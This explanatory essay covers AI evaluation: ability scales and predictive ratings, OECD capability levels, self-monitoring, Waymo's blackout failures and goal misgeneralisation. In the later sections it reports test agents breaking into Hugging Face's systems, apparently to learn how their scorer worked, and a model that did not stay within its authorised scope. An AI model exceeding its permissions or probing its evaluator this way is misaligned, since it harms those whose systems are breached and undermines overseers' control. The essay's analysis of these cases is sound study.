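Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, a paper in *Nature* with Hernández-Orallo among its authors, rate questions on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowing what one doesn't know. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability:

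- Atypicality is how unusual the question is. A model may answer a common question from memory.
- Volume is how much work the question contains. Ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, but they need no more mathematical ability.

A separate rating from 0 to 100 shows how hard the answer is to guess, since a lucky guess is much more likely with four answer options than with none.

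Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, meaning no demand, to "5+", and has a written rubric with three example questions per level. In one well-known puzzle, for example, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The researchers suggest rating this puzzle 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which reuses the rubrics, describes the ratings as the requirements that "a fully competent solver must satisfy".

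To make a 3 on one scale comparable with a 3 on another, the researchers used a rule of thumb that each level is ten times harder for people than the one before. By this rule, nearly everyone can answer a level 1 question, about one person in a hundred can answer a level 3 question, and about one in ten thousand can answer a level 5 question. They took the idea from education statistics and left proper calibration to future work.

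They collected questions from 20 benchmarks published in 2024, covering 63 tasks, and removed those that seemed ambiguous, had doubtful answers or were hard to grade. This left 16,108 questions, which they call the ADeLe battery (for "annotated demand levels"). OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every question on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question, and then met to settle large disagreements. They measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would produce. Agreement among the researchers averaged 0.83 before the meeting, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged 0.86. Researchers generally consider anything above 0.7 good.

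However, the index can be fairly high even when raters disagree. By its usual formula, two raters who differed by exactly one level on every question would score about 0.83. The results therefore show that GPT-4o was typically within about one level of the human raters. This is a rough measurement, since one level is the difference between 82% and 50% success for the first system in the table above. The human raters had also helped develop the scales, so outsiders working only from the rubrics might agree less.

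### From answers to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five of Meta's Llama models and four small reasoning models from DeepSeek. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84% for its o1. For each model, the researchers fitted 18 curves, one per scale, and summarised each curve as an ability score.

Most questions make several demands at once, so a model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic. To limit this problem, the researchers used a question for a given scale only if none of its other demands was higher than its demand on that scale. For the natural sciences, this left 3,785 questions. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of them right, and the fitted curve gave it an ability of 4.3.

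They use this example to explain why an ability is more informative than an average. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions to the test, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3.

The profiles can also explain results that look contradictory. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so the two scores could be used to support opposite answers to whether the model "can reason". The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the hard olympiad problems demand around 4 and sometimes 5.

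A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to what it measures. The researchers checked whether each of the 20 benchmarks covered a good range of the demands it was supposed to test and made few other demands, and none did both. MedCalcBench, for example, consists of medical calculations, but its questions vary most in how much text a model has to search through.

Across the 15 models, larger ones mostly had more knowledge. Training models to reason at length improved their logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, their understanding of other minds. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest.

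The ability estimates for the strongest models are less certain. The battery has very few good questions at the top level, and the best models still answer many of those correctly, so nobody has observed where their success falls to 50%. The researchers assume that success drops to zero at an imaginary level 20 and give that assumption half the total weight when fitting each curve. An estimate of 6 or 7 therefore depends a good deal on the assumption. Models released since then are stronger, so the battery would need harder questions to measure them well.

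At the other end, the curves of weak models start well below 100% even at a demand of 0. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues suggest treating this starting point as a kind of base reliability, because a weak model may not understand that it is supposed to answer. They also concede that, because of how they chose questions, the curves depend somewhat on which demands tend to occur together in the battery. Abilities are therefore less sensitive than averages to the choice of questions, but they still depend on it to some degree.

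### Predicting success on new questions

The obvious way to use a profile is to look for a demand that exceeds the matching ability. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues imagine a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, facing a question whose demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

Turning this into a probability takes a further assumption. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the chances of meeting the four demands are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If the system has to meet all of them independently, its chance of success is their product, about 7%. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, some kind of average is better. The researchers tried several averages across all 18 scales, including the geometric mean, which gives 52% in this example. The choice of method therefore changes the forecast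 from likely failure to roughly even odds.

They made their best predictions directly from a question's 18 demand ratings and its guessability, without using the ability profiles. For each model, they trained a program on the model's record on other questions to make these predictions. They compared it with two programs that used the question's text instead. One worked from a numerical summary of the words, and the other was a small Llama model that took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor. The program that used the ratings took about four seconds, not counting the time needed to produce the ratings.

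The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question.

On questions from familiar tasks, the ratings and the trained Llama model both scored about 0.84. When the researchers held back whole tasks, the ratings scored 0.81, the Llama model 0.79 and the word summary 0.74. When they held back whole benchmarks, the score for the ratings fell to 0.75 and the other two scores fell much further. The forecasts from the ratings were well calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

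Beating a program that reads the text is a good result, but the supplement includes a simpler baseline. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and made predictions from that rating alone.

| Information used for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Five of the scales and guessability | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
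| Atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full set of scales beats the single rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks, where good predictions are most needed. Most of the scales add very little on new benchmarks, because five of them plus guessability do almost as well as the full set. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the training data and a shortage of very hard questions. They expect a broader battery to restore the lost accuracy, which is plausible but untested.

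An AUROC of 0.75 would help the insurer decide which claims a clerk should check first, but it is too low to justify leaving the rest unchecked, because the program would get one in four of these comparisons wrong. The questions in the battery also come with all the necessary facts and an agreed answer. The researchers dropped about 12% of the questions near the end because two models did not both give confident, matching grades to GPT-4o's answers, but an insurer can't drop its ambiguous claims.

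### The OECD's coarser levels

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators cover nine domains, including language, social interaction, problem solving and creativity. Each domain has five levels, and experts assign systems to a level by comparing existing tests and examples with written descriptions of the levels. The OECD wants to show policy makers how AI compares with human skills, and it calls the indicators a beta version. It put the most advanced language models of the time at roughly level 3 for language and ChatGPT 4o at level 2 for social interaction.

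A level does not include a success rate, so it shows roughly how demanding a task a system can do but not how reliably the system does it. One level can also cover very uneven performance. On problem solving, the OECD places language models at level 3 for accepting problems in everyday language but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they can handle.

In the indicators, coping with unfamiliar situations is a feature of the higher levels, but the level at which it first appears varies by scale. On the social interaction scale, level 2 systems already apply what they learn in one encounter to the next. In problem solving, learning from experience first appears at level 4. On the language scale, level 3 systems improve when developers fine-tune them, level 4 links continuous learning to new releases, and only level 5 describes a system that adapts without separate rounds of training.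 Someone who knows that a system is at level 3, but not on which scale, therefore cannot tell whether it adapts during use.

A ministry planning its schools could use the OECD's levels, but an insurer choosing between agents A and B needs something closer to Zhou and colleagues' finer ratings.

### Is the rating circular?

People wrote the 18 scales and GPT-4o applied them, so the ratings could reflect how GPT-4o in particular rates difficulty. There is some reason to suspect this, since the predictions were most accurate for GPT-4o's own success.

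When the researchers repeated the work with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, the predictions were about as good (0.84, 0.81 and 0.74), and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. GPT-4o was also no more likely to fail the questions on which its ratings differed from human ratings. These checks make it unlikely that the results depend on one model's particular biases, though two language models could share the same biases. With a much smaller Llama model as the rater, the prediction scores fell to 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71, so the quality of the rater matters.

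Successful prediction is the better defence of the scales, because whether a model answers correctly does not depend on who rated the questions. But many different sets of scales could predict equally well, so the results support using these 18 as a tool more strongly than they support the claim that machines have 18 separate abilities.

### Questions that people find easy

The levels refer to how many people could answer a question, which would be a poor basis for measuring machines if different things were difficult for them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, an earlier *Nature* paper by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and others (2024), reported that questions easier for people were generally easier for the models too, so human difficulty put a model's successes in roughly the right order. But no range of questions was so easy that users could trust the models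 not to make mistakes. The paper is often cited more loosely, for the finding that models fail at things people find easy.

The 2026 results support the first half of that finding. On 17 of the 18 scales, success tended to fall as the demand rose, counting only questions where that demand was the highest of the 18. The exception was spatial reasoning, which few questions in the battery tested heavily. Models seem to make fewer mistakes on easy questions than in 2024, but they still make some. GPT-4o scored between 95% and 99% on four of the five benchmarks with low demands on every scale, and 89% on the fifth. The study tested no model released after early 2025, so it does not show how far newer models have reduced these mistakes.

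Some hard questions are also easier for a model than their rating suggests. GPT-4o correctly chose the best manual treatment for back pain in a patient whose breast cancer had spread to her bones, although both GPT-4o and the human raters had given the question a 5 for applied science. Few people know the answer, but the model may well have been trained on a medical textbook that contains it. Zhou and colleagues say that either the rating was wrong or something outside their scales affected the result. The share of people who could answer a question seems a doubtful measure of how much it demands of a model, at least for knowledge.

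Human intuition does not appear to be a better alternative. The supplement cites an experiment by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed at a task.

### A demand that nobody listed

The insurer's most serious difficulty is that a new payout cap may not change any of the ratings. A capped claim contains about as much text as an ordinary one and requires similar knowledge and reasoning. If the two get the same ratings, a program that uses only the ratings has to make the same forecast for both, just as Mahran's systems have to respond the same way to situations they cannot tell apart.

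Suppose that one claim in sixteen has changed and that all claims get the same ratings. A program trained on agent A's results would forecast about 95% success for every claim. That is agent A's true average, so the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but they would not show that agent A does far worse on changed claims.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem. A model can answer two wordings of a question differently, even though both wordings would usually get the same ratings.

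One reply is that atypicality is on the list, so unusual claims should get a higher rating. That might work for the drone, which looks odd to anyone who reads the claim. It is less likely to work for the cap, because nothing on the claim form looks different.

The researchers' main reply is that they expect others to add scales. A new scale qualifies if it is general, people can understand it, and many tasks could rate high on it and low on the others. The insurer could add a scale for how much the right payout differs from what similar claims used to get. This would separate capped claims from ordinary ones and might predict agent A's failures quite well. But to rate a claim on that scale, GPT-4o would have to know about the cap and apply it correctly, and the insurer wanted to find out whether its agents could do that.

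## Recognising limits and keeping to them

No list of demands will ever be complete, so a claims agent will sometimes meet a case that nobody has rated or tested it on. Its skill at settling claims still matters then, but so does whether it recognises that the case may be beyond it and passes the claim to a person. It also matters whether the agent keeps to its *authorised scope*, meaning the actions and resources that the insurer has permitted it to use for the task.

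### Does reliability require self-monitoring?

Some philosophers define reliability as consistent competence. A system is reliable in their sense if it has succeeded at its task so far, will keep succeeding, and would also succeed in other relevant situations. This is broader than reliability under stated conditions, because the relevant situations may include ones where the rules have changed.

They argue that such consistency requires a simple kind of metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. The system has to take its own decisions as input, compare them with an internal model of its performance, evaluate the result, and use that evaluation to adjust later decisions. It doesn't have to be conscious to do this.

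The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania use, shows what self-monitoring might add. When someone reports that a child is being mistreated, the tool scores how likely welfare services are to become involved in the long term. Staff must investigate cases above a certain score and decide for themselves whether to investigate the rest. The proposal is to add a second number for how far staff can rely on the score, since 18 out of 20 deserves more weight at 80% confidence than at 20%. This second number has to vary from case to case, or staff couldn't use it to identify which scores to doubt.

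Experiments suggest that well-calibrated confidence scores help people decide when to rely on a system. But a confidence score can only reflect what the tool has data about. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and the tool tends to raise its risk score with each allegation. Staff may suspect the callers' motives, but the tool has no information about them. If repeated allegations usually preceded real trouble in its data, the tool could give such a family a high risk score with high confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent language models are much better calibrated than older ones, but good calibration on ordinary cases doesn't remove this problem.

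A system can also be reliable without monitoring itself, as a padlock is. Self-monitoring is most useful when a system may face conditions it was not tested in, and even then a person or a separate program could do the monitoring.

### Who assesses the agent, and against what?

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of it so that it can do its tasks to a desired standard. The evaluator may be a user, a designer, a separate monitoring program or the agent itself.

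One example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. Roadside sensors give uncertain information about where the gang is, and a dispatcher decides whether the truck should set out. The standard for judging a run might be a delivery time, a share of successful runs, or a limit on damaged doughnuts or police tickets. The bakery's owner and a city official could therefore judge the same run differently.

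The assessment ends with a competency statement, which can be general or tied to particular conditions. One of their examples is that the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, while the sensors are between 0 and 30 °C. A dispatcher who reads this on a 38 °C day knows that it doesn't apply.

Israelsen and colleagues propose five indicators from which an agent could put together such a statement.

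| Indicator | Question | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Has the agent correctly turned the user's wishes into a task? | The dispatcher's preferences are uncertain |
| Model and data validity | Does its model match the world well enough? | The model divides space and time too coarsely |
| Solver quality | Is its method of choosing a plan good enough? | It has time to try only a few possible plans |
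| Expected outcome | Is the plan likely to lead to a good result? | The dispatcher adds a distant stop or an earlier deadline |
| Past experience | How have similar tasks gone? | Earlier runs on the same roads went badly |

The expected outcome is the easiest to explain. In simplified form, the method works like this:

1. The dispatcher sets a standard, such as delivery within 30 minutes.
2. The agent plans a route, using its model of the roads and the gang.
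3. It simulates the run many times, with the gang moving differently each time.
4. It compares each simulated result with the standard and records the margin.
5. It turns the margins into a rating, which the dispatcher sees before the truck leaves.

The margins matter to a dispatcher because a pass rate doesn't show how early or late the truck arrives. In an invented example, the truck takes 20 minutes in 90% of simulated runs on one route and 35 minutes in the rest. On a second route, it takes 29 minutes in 90% of runs and two hours in the rest. Both routes meet the 30-minute standard 90% of the time. But averaged over all runs, the first has 9 minutes to spare and half a minute of lateness, while the second has 0.9 minutes to spare and 9 minutes of lateness.

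Israelsen and colleagues worked out how to calculate two of the indicators, expected outcome and solver quality, and report that both behaved as intended in simulations of the truck. However, both indicators largely depend on the agent's model of the world being correct. If the gang has bought a van and the model contains only motorcycles, the simulated truck will get through and the agent will forecast success. The indicator for model validity is meant to detect such errors by comparing the model's predictions with the agent's observations, but Israelsen and colleagues leave it and two others for later work. It would also detect an error only after something unexpected had happened, which for the truck might be the theft.

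Other researchers have agents check their own design assumptions as they work. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex agent rests on a very large number of assumptions, and that its designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. This is a good reason not to rely on these checks alone, but some assumptions are both important and easy to check. A claims agent could check every morning whether any statute it relies on has changed, which would reveal the payout cap.

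### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Each robotaxi company specifies an *operational design domain*, the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its cars are designed to drive. This is the same idea as an operating envelope, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes a description of it for every company with a permit. A car also needs a safe fallback for when it can't carry on, usually pulling over or stopping. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, also has remote workers who respond to the cars' requests for information.

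On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that videos that day showed Waymo cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. Yet the cars had a correct rule for the situation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But the software sometimes sends requests for a remote worker to confirm that the car may go, and these requests surged during the blackout.

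Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions until an answer came. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

This can happen quickly. In an invented example, 20 remote workers need 30 seconds for each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next will wait seven and a half minutes. Each request is sensible on its own, but the fallback fails because a blackout makes hundreds of cars send requests at once. A company that tested its cars one at a time would never see the problem.

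Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The company says that over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and that some had nothing to do with dark traffic lights. But the 96% doesn't show how long the stops lasted, since it would include a car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes and then drove on.

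The city's records are incomplete too. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, most of it on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, so suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets. The agency acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

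Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer requests. Both changes are sensible, but they prepare the fleet for the next blackout and may do little for an earthquake. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. SFMTA asks for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for joint exercises to test them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at a later hearing Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

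During the blackout, cars waited at junctions that they could usually have crossed. Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake, driving where they shouldn't. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. A month earlier, Waymo had paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. It also paused service in San Francisco in November after several cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes the mayor's call for statewide standards after gridlock involving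 Waymo cars during a scheduled event, the Fourth of July celebrations.

A company can set its cars to request help more or less readily, but this mostly trades needless requests against missed ones. To reduce both, the cars have to get better at recognising what is in front of them. If the software mistakes a closed ramp for an open one, it registers no uncertainty and so doesn't request help, just as nothing prompted the screening tool to flag its score. The cars can still be reliable in the ordinary sense, because they make tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California and can have a very good average record despite all of these failures.

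### When the skill carries over and the goal does not

An agent may also cope well with new surroundings while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then put it elsewhere, the agent still dealt skilfully with the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

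During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward, so nothing in the reward favoured the goal the researchers intended. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal doesn't. Shah and colleagues, also writing in 2022, emphasised that it can happen even when developers specify the reward correctly. The word "goal" need not mean that the agent wants anything. By Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, the agent was not trying to get the coin, because moving the coin barely changed what it did.

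An agent that clumsily falls into a pit and one that runs past the coin both miss the reward, so we could not tell them apart by score alone. The clumsy agent needs more practice at jumping. Levels with the coin in varied places would help the other agent, whereas more practice on the same levels would only reinforce its habit of running to the right.

A claims agent could go wrong in a similar way if its developer trained it on customers' satisfaction ratings. As long as customers expect the correct payout, the agent will look perfect. When the legislature caps payouts, an agent that has learned to please customers will overpay them, and a skilled one may find plausible clauses to justify the overpayment.

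Two events at OpenAI in 2026 involved agents or models that went beyond what they were allowed to do. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

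The behaviour alone doesn't establish that these are cases of goal misgeneralisation. An agent may leave its scope because training gave it a different goal, because it misunderstood the limits, or because nobody stated them clearly. Whatever the cause, the agents in July needed considerable skill to do what they did. They would have scored highly on a test that measured only whether they could get results in unfamiliar surroundings.

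### Is keeping to scope part of competence?

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) distinguish competence from alignment. They call an assistant competent if it has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do, and aligned if it fits its users' values and interests. They think users should ask whether the developer, as well as the assistant, is competent and aligned. In one of their examples, an assistant seems to book holidays to suit the user but is more likely to choose airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. It may be very good at booking holidays, and making it better at this would not solve the user's problem.

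Competence and alignment are not fully separate. Manzini and colleagues include under competence the expectation that an assistant will not do what it is not supposed to do, so leaving its scope could also count as incompetence. One of their cases of misalignment is a medical assistant that gives convincing but unsafe advice after its developers trained it on a forum where non-experts discuss illnesses. That assistant seems to lack medical skill at least as much as it lacks the right aims.

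Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, also think trustworthiness requires more than skill. They discuss systems that help people decide whether someone qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment. They consider such a system trustworthy if it is competent at its assigned task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both. Suppose a customer files a claim a week late because she was in a coma. An agent that rejects the claim may have applied the deadline accurately, but it has not responded to the morally important fact that she was in a coma. Purves and colleagues think of AI as part of a larger institution, so a clerk who reviews such rejections could presumably respond to the facts that the software does not.

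San Francisco officials lack the public evidence to check whether stops by Waymo's cars were harmless. The company claims confidentiality for detailed records of where the cars stood still and for how long, so the city has no access to them.

Others put everything under competence. Søgaard includes goodwill in it, arguing that machines do not hold back abilities they have. Israelsen and colleagues list alignment with the user's intent among their five indicators of competency. A good argument for this is that a task normally includes its limits. If the insurer asks an agent to settle a claim using only the policy file, and the agent also reads the customer's private medical records, it has not done the task the insurer set. Pan and colleagues would count that as a failure however accurate the payout was.

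The main reason to keep scope separate is that extra skill can make a disregard for limits more harmful. Suppose agent E tries to exceed its scope in 2% of tasks and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, while agent F tries in only 1% of tasks but succeeds in 60% of its attempts. Agent E causes one breach per thousand tasks and agent F causes six. A single score that rewarded agent F for trying less often and for being more skilful would mislead its owner, because agent F causes more breaches.

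Some failures to keep to scope are still failures of competence, as when an agent opens another customer's file because it has not understood that a new privacy rule forbids this. If it understands the rule and opens the file anyway, teaching it more about privacy law won't help. An evaluator could try to tell the two cases apart by asking the agent, in a separate test, whether the action is allowed. A correct answer would suggest that the agent had the relevant knowledge, but not that it used it at the time. The second case is also a problem for Søgaard's view, because an agent that can follow a rule and doesn't has, in effect, held back a competence.

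It seems best to treat recognising limits as part of competence, and keeping to them as a separate condition with its own record. Agents whose owners set the wrong limits are a harder problem. A claims agent might notice from photographs of a burst pipe that the customer's boiler is dangerous, but have permission to contact only the claims department. It should probably alert a person who has the authority to contact others. This will sometimes be too slow, but if an agent decides for itself when to exceed its permissions, its owner can't rely on those limits when planning.

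### The case for a narrow system

If limits are hard to recognise and dangerous to exceed, an owner may do better with a system that does one thing predictably and hands over everything else. The case for such a system is strongest where new situations are rare or mistakes are very serious.

Suppose the insurer adds a rule to agent A that makes it pass unfamiliar claims to a clerk. This narrow version still gets 99% of the familiar claims it handles right, and 40% of any changed claims that it fails to pass on. It needlessly passes on 5% of familiar claims. Agent B handles everything itself, with its usual 96% and 85%. If the clerks make no mistakes, the numbers of mistakes per thousand claims are:

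| Share of claims that have changed | Narrow, if it recognises 90% of changed claims | Narrow, if it recognises 20% | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 | 19 | 42 |
| 50% | 35 | 245 | 95 |

When only 2% of claims have changed, the narrow system makes far fewer mistakes than agent B, even if it recognises few of the changes. If it recognises 90% of them, it passes 67 claims per thousand to the clerks, or about two for every mistake it avoids. This is worthwhile if a mistake costs much more than a clerk's time.

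California's regulator took the narrow option for Waymo in November 2026. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the company's cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November, and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles controlling traffic the next day. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in every city where it offered them. CBS News notes that the November incidents came after corrective actions for similar ones in May, which makes the regulator's caution easier to understand. Construction zones are a small part of a freeway network, but a mistake in one could kill a road worker. The cars can still drive on city streets.

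Another advantage of narrow permissions is that they work whether or not the agent recognises its own limits. An agent with no access to large payments can't make one by mistake. Manzini and colleagues mention such safeguards, including blocks on certain actions and regular pauses for the user to review and authorise what the agent is doing.

But a narrow system still has to recognise when it should stop. In the table, when half the claims have changed and the narrow system recognises only 20% of the changed ones, it makes more than twice as many mistakes as agent B. At that recognition rate, agent B is better once more than about 8.5% of claims have changed. The payout cap is the kind of change that a narrow system might miss.

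Handing work over also requires people who have time to take it. At 90% recognition, the narrow system passes on 475 claims per thousand when half of them have changed. If the clerks can deal with 100, the other 375 customers wait, as Waymo's cars waited for their remote workers. Stopping is also unsafe in some jobs. A claim can sit in a queue overnight without hurting anyone, but a stationary car can block an ambulance, so even the fallback has to suit the circumstances.

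The insurer could use agent B but have it pass on the claims it is unsure about and give it the same narrow permissions as agent A. An agent's permissions can be much narrower than its abilities. But limits that hold agent A may not hold a more skilful agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be isolated.
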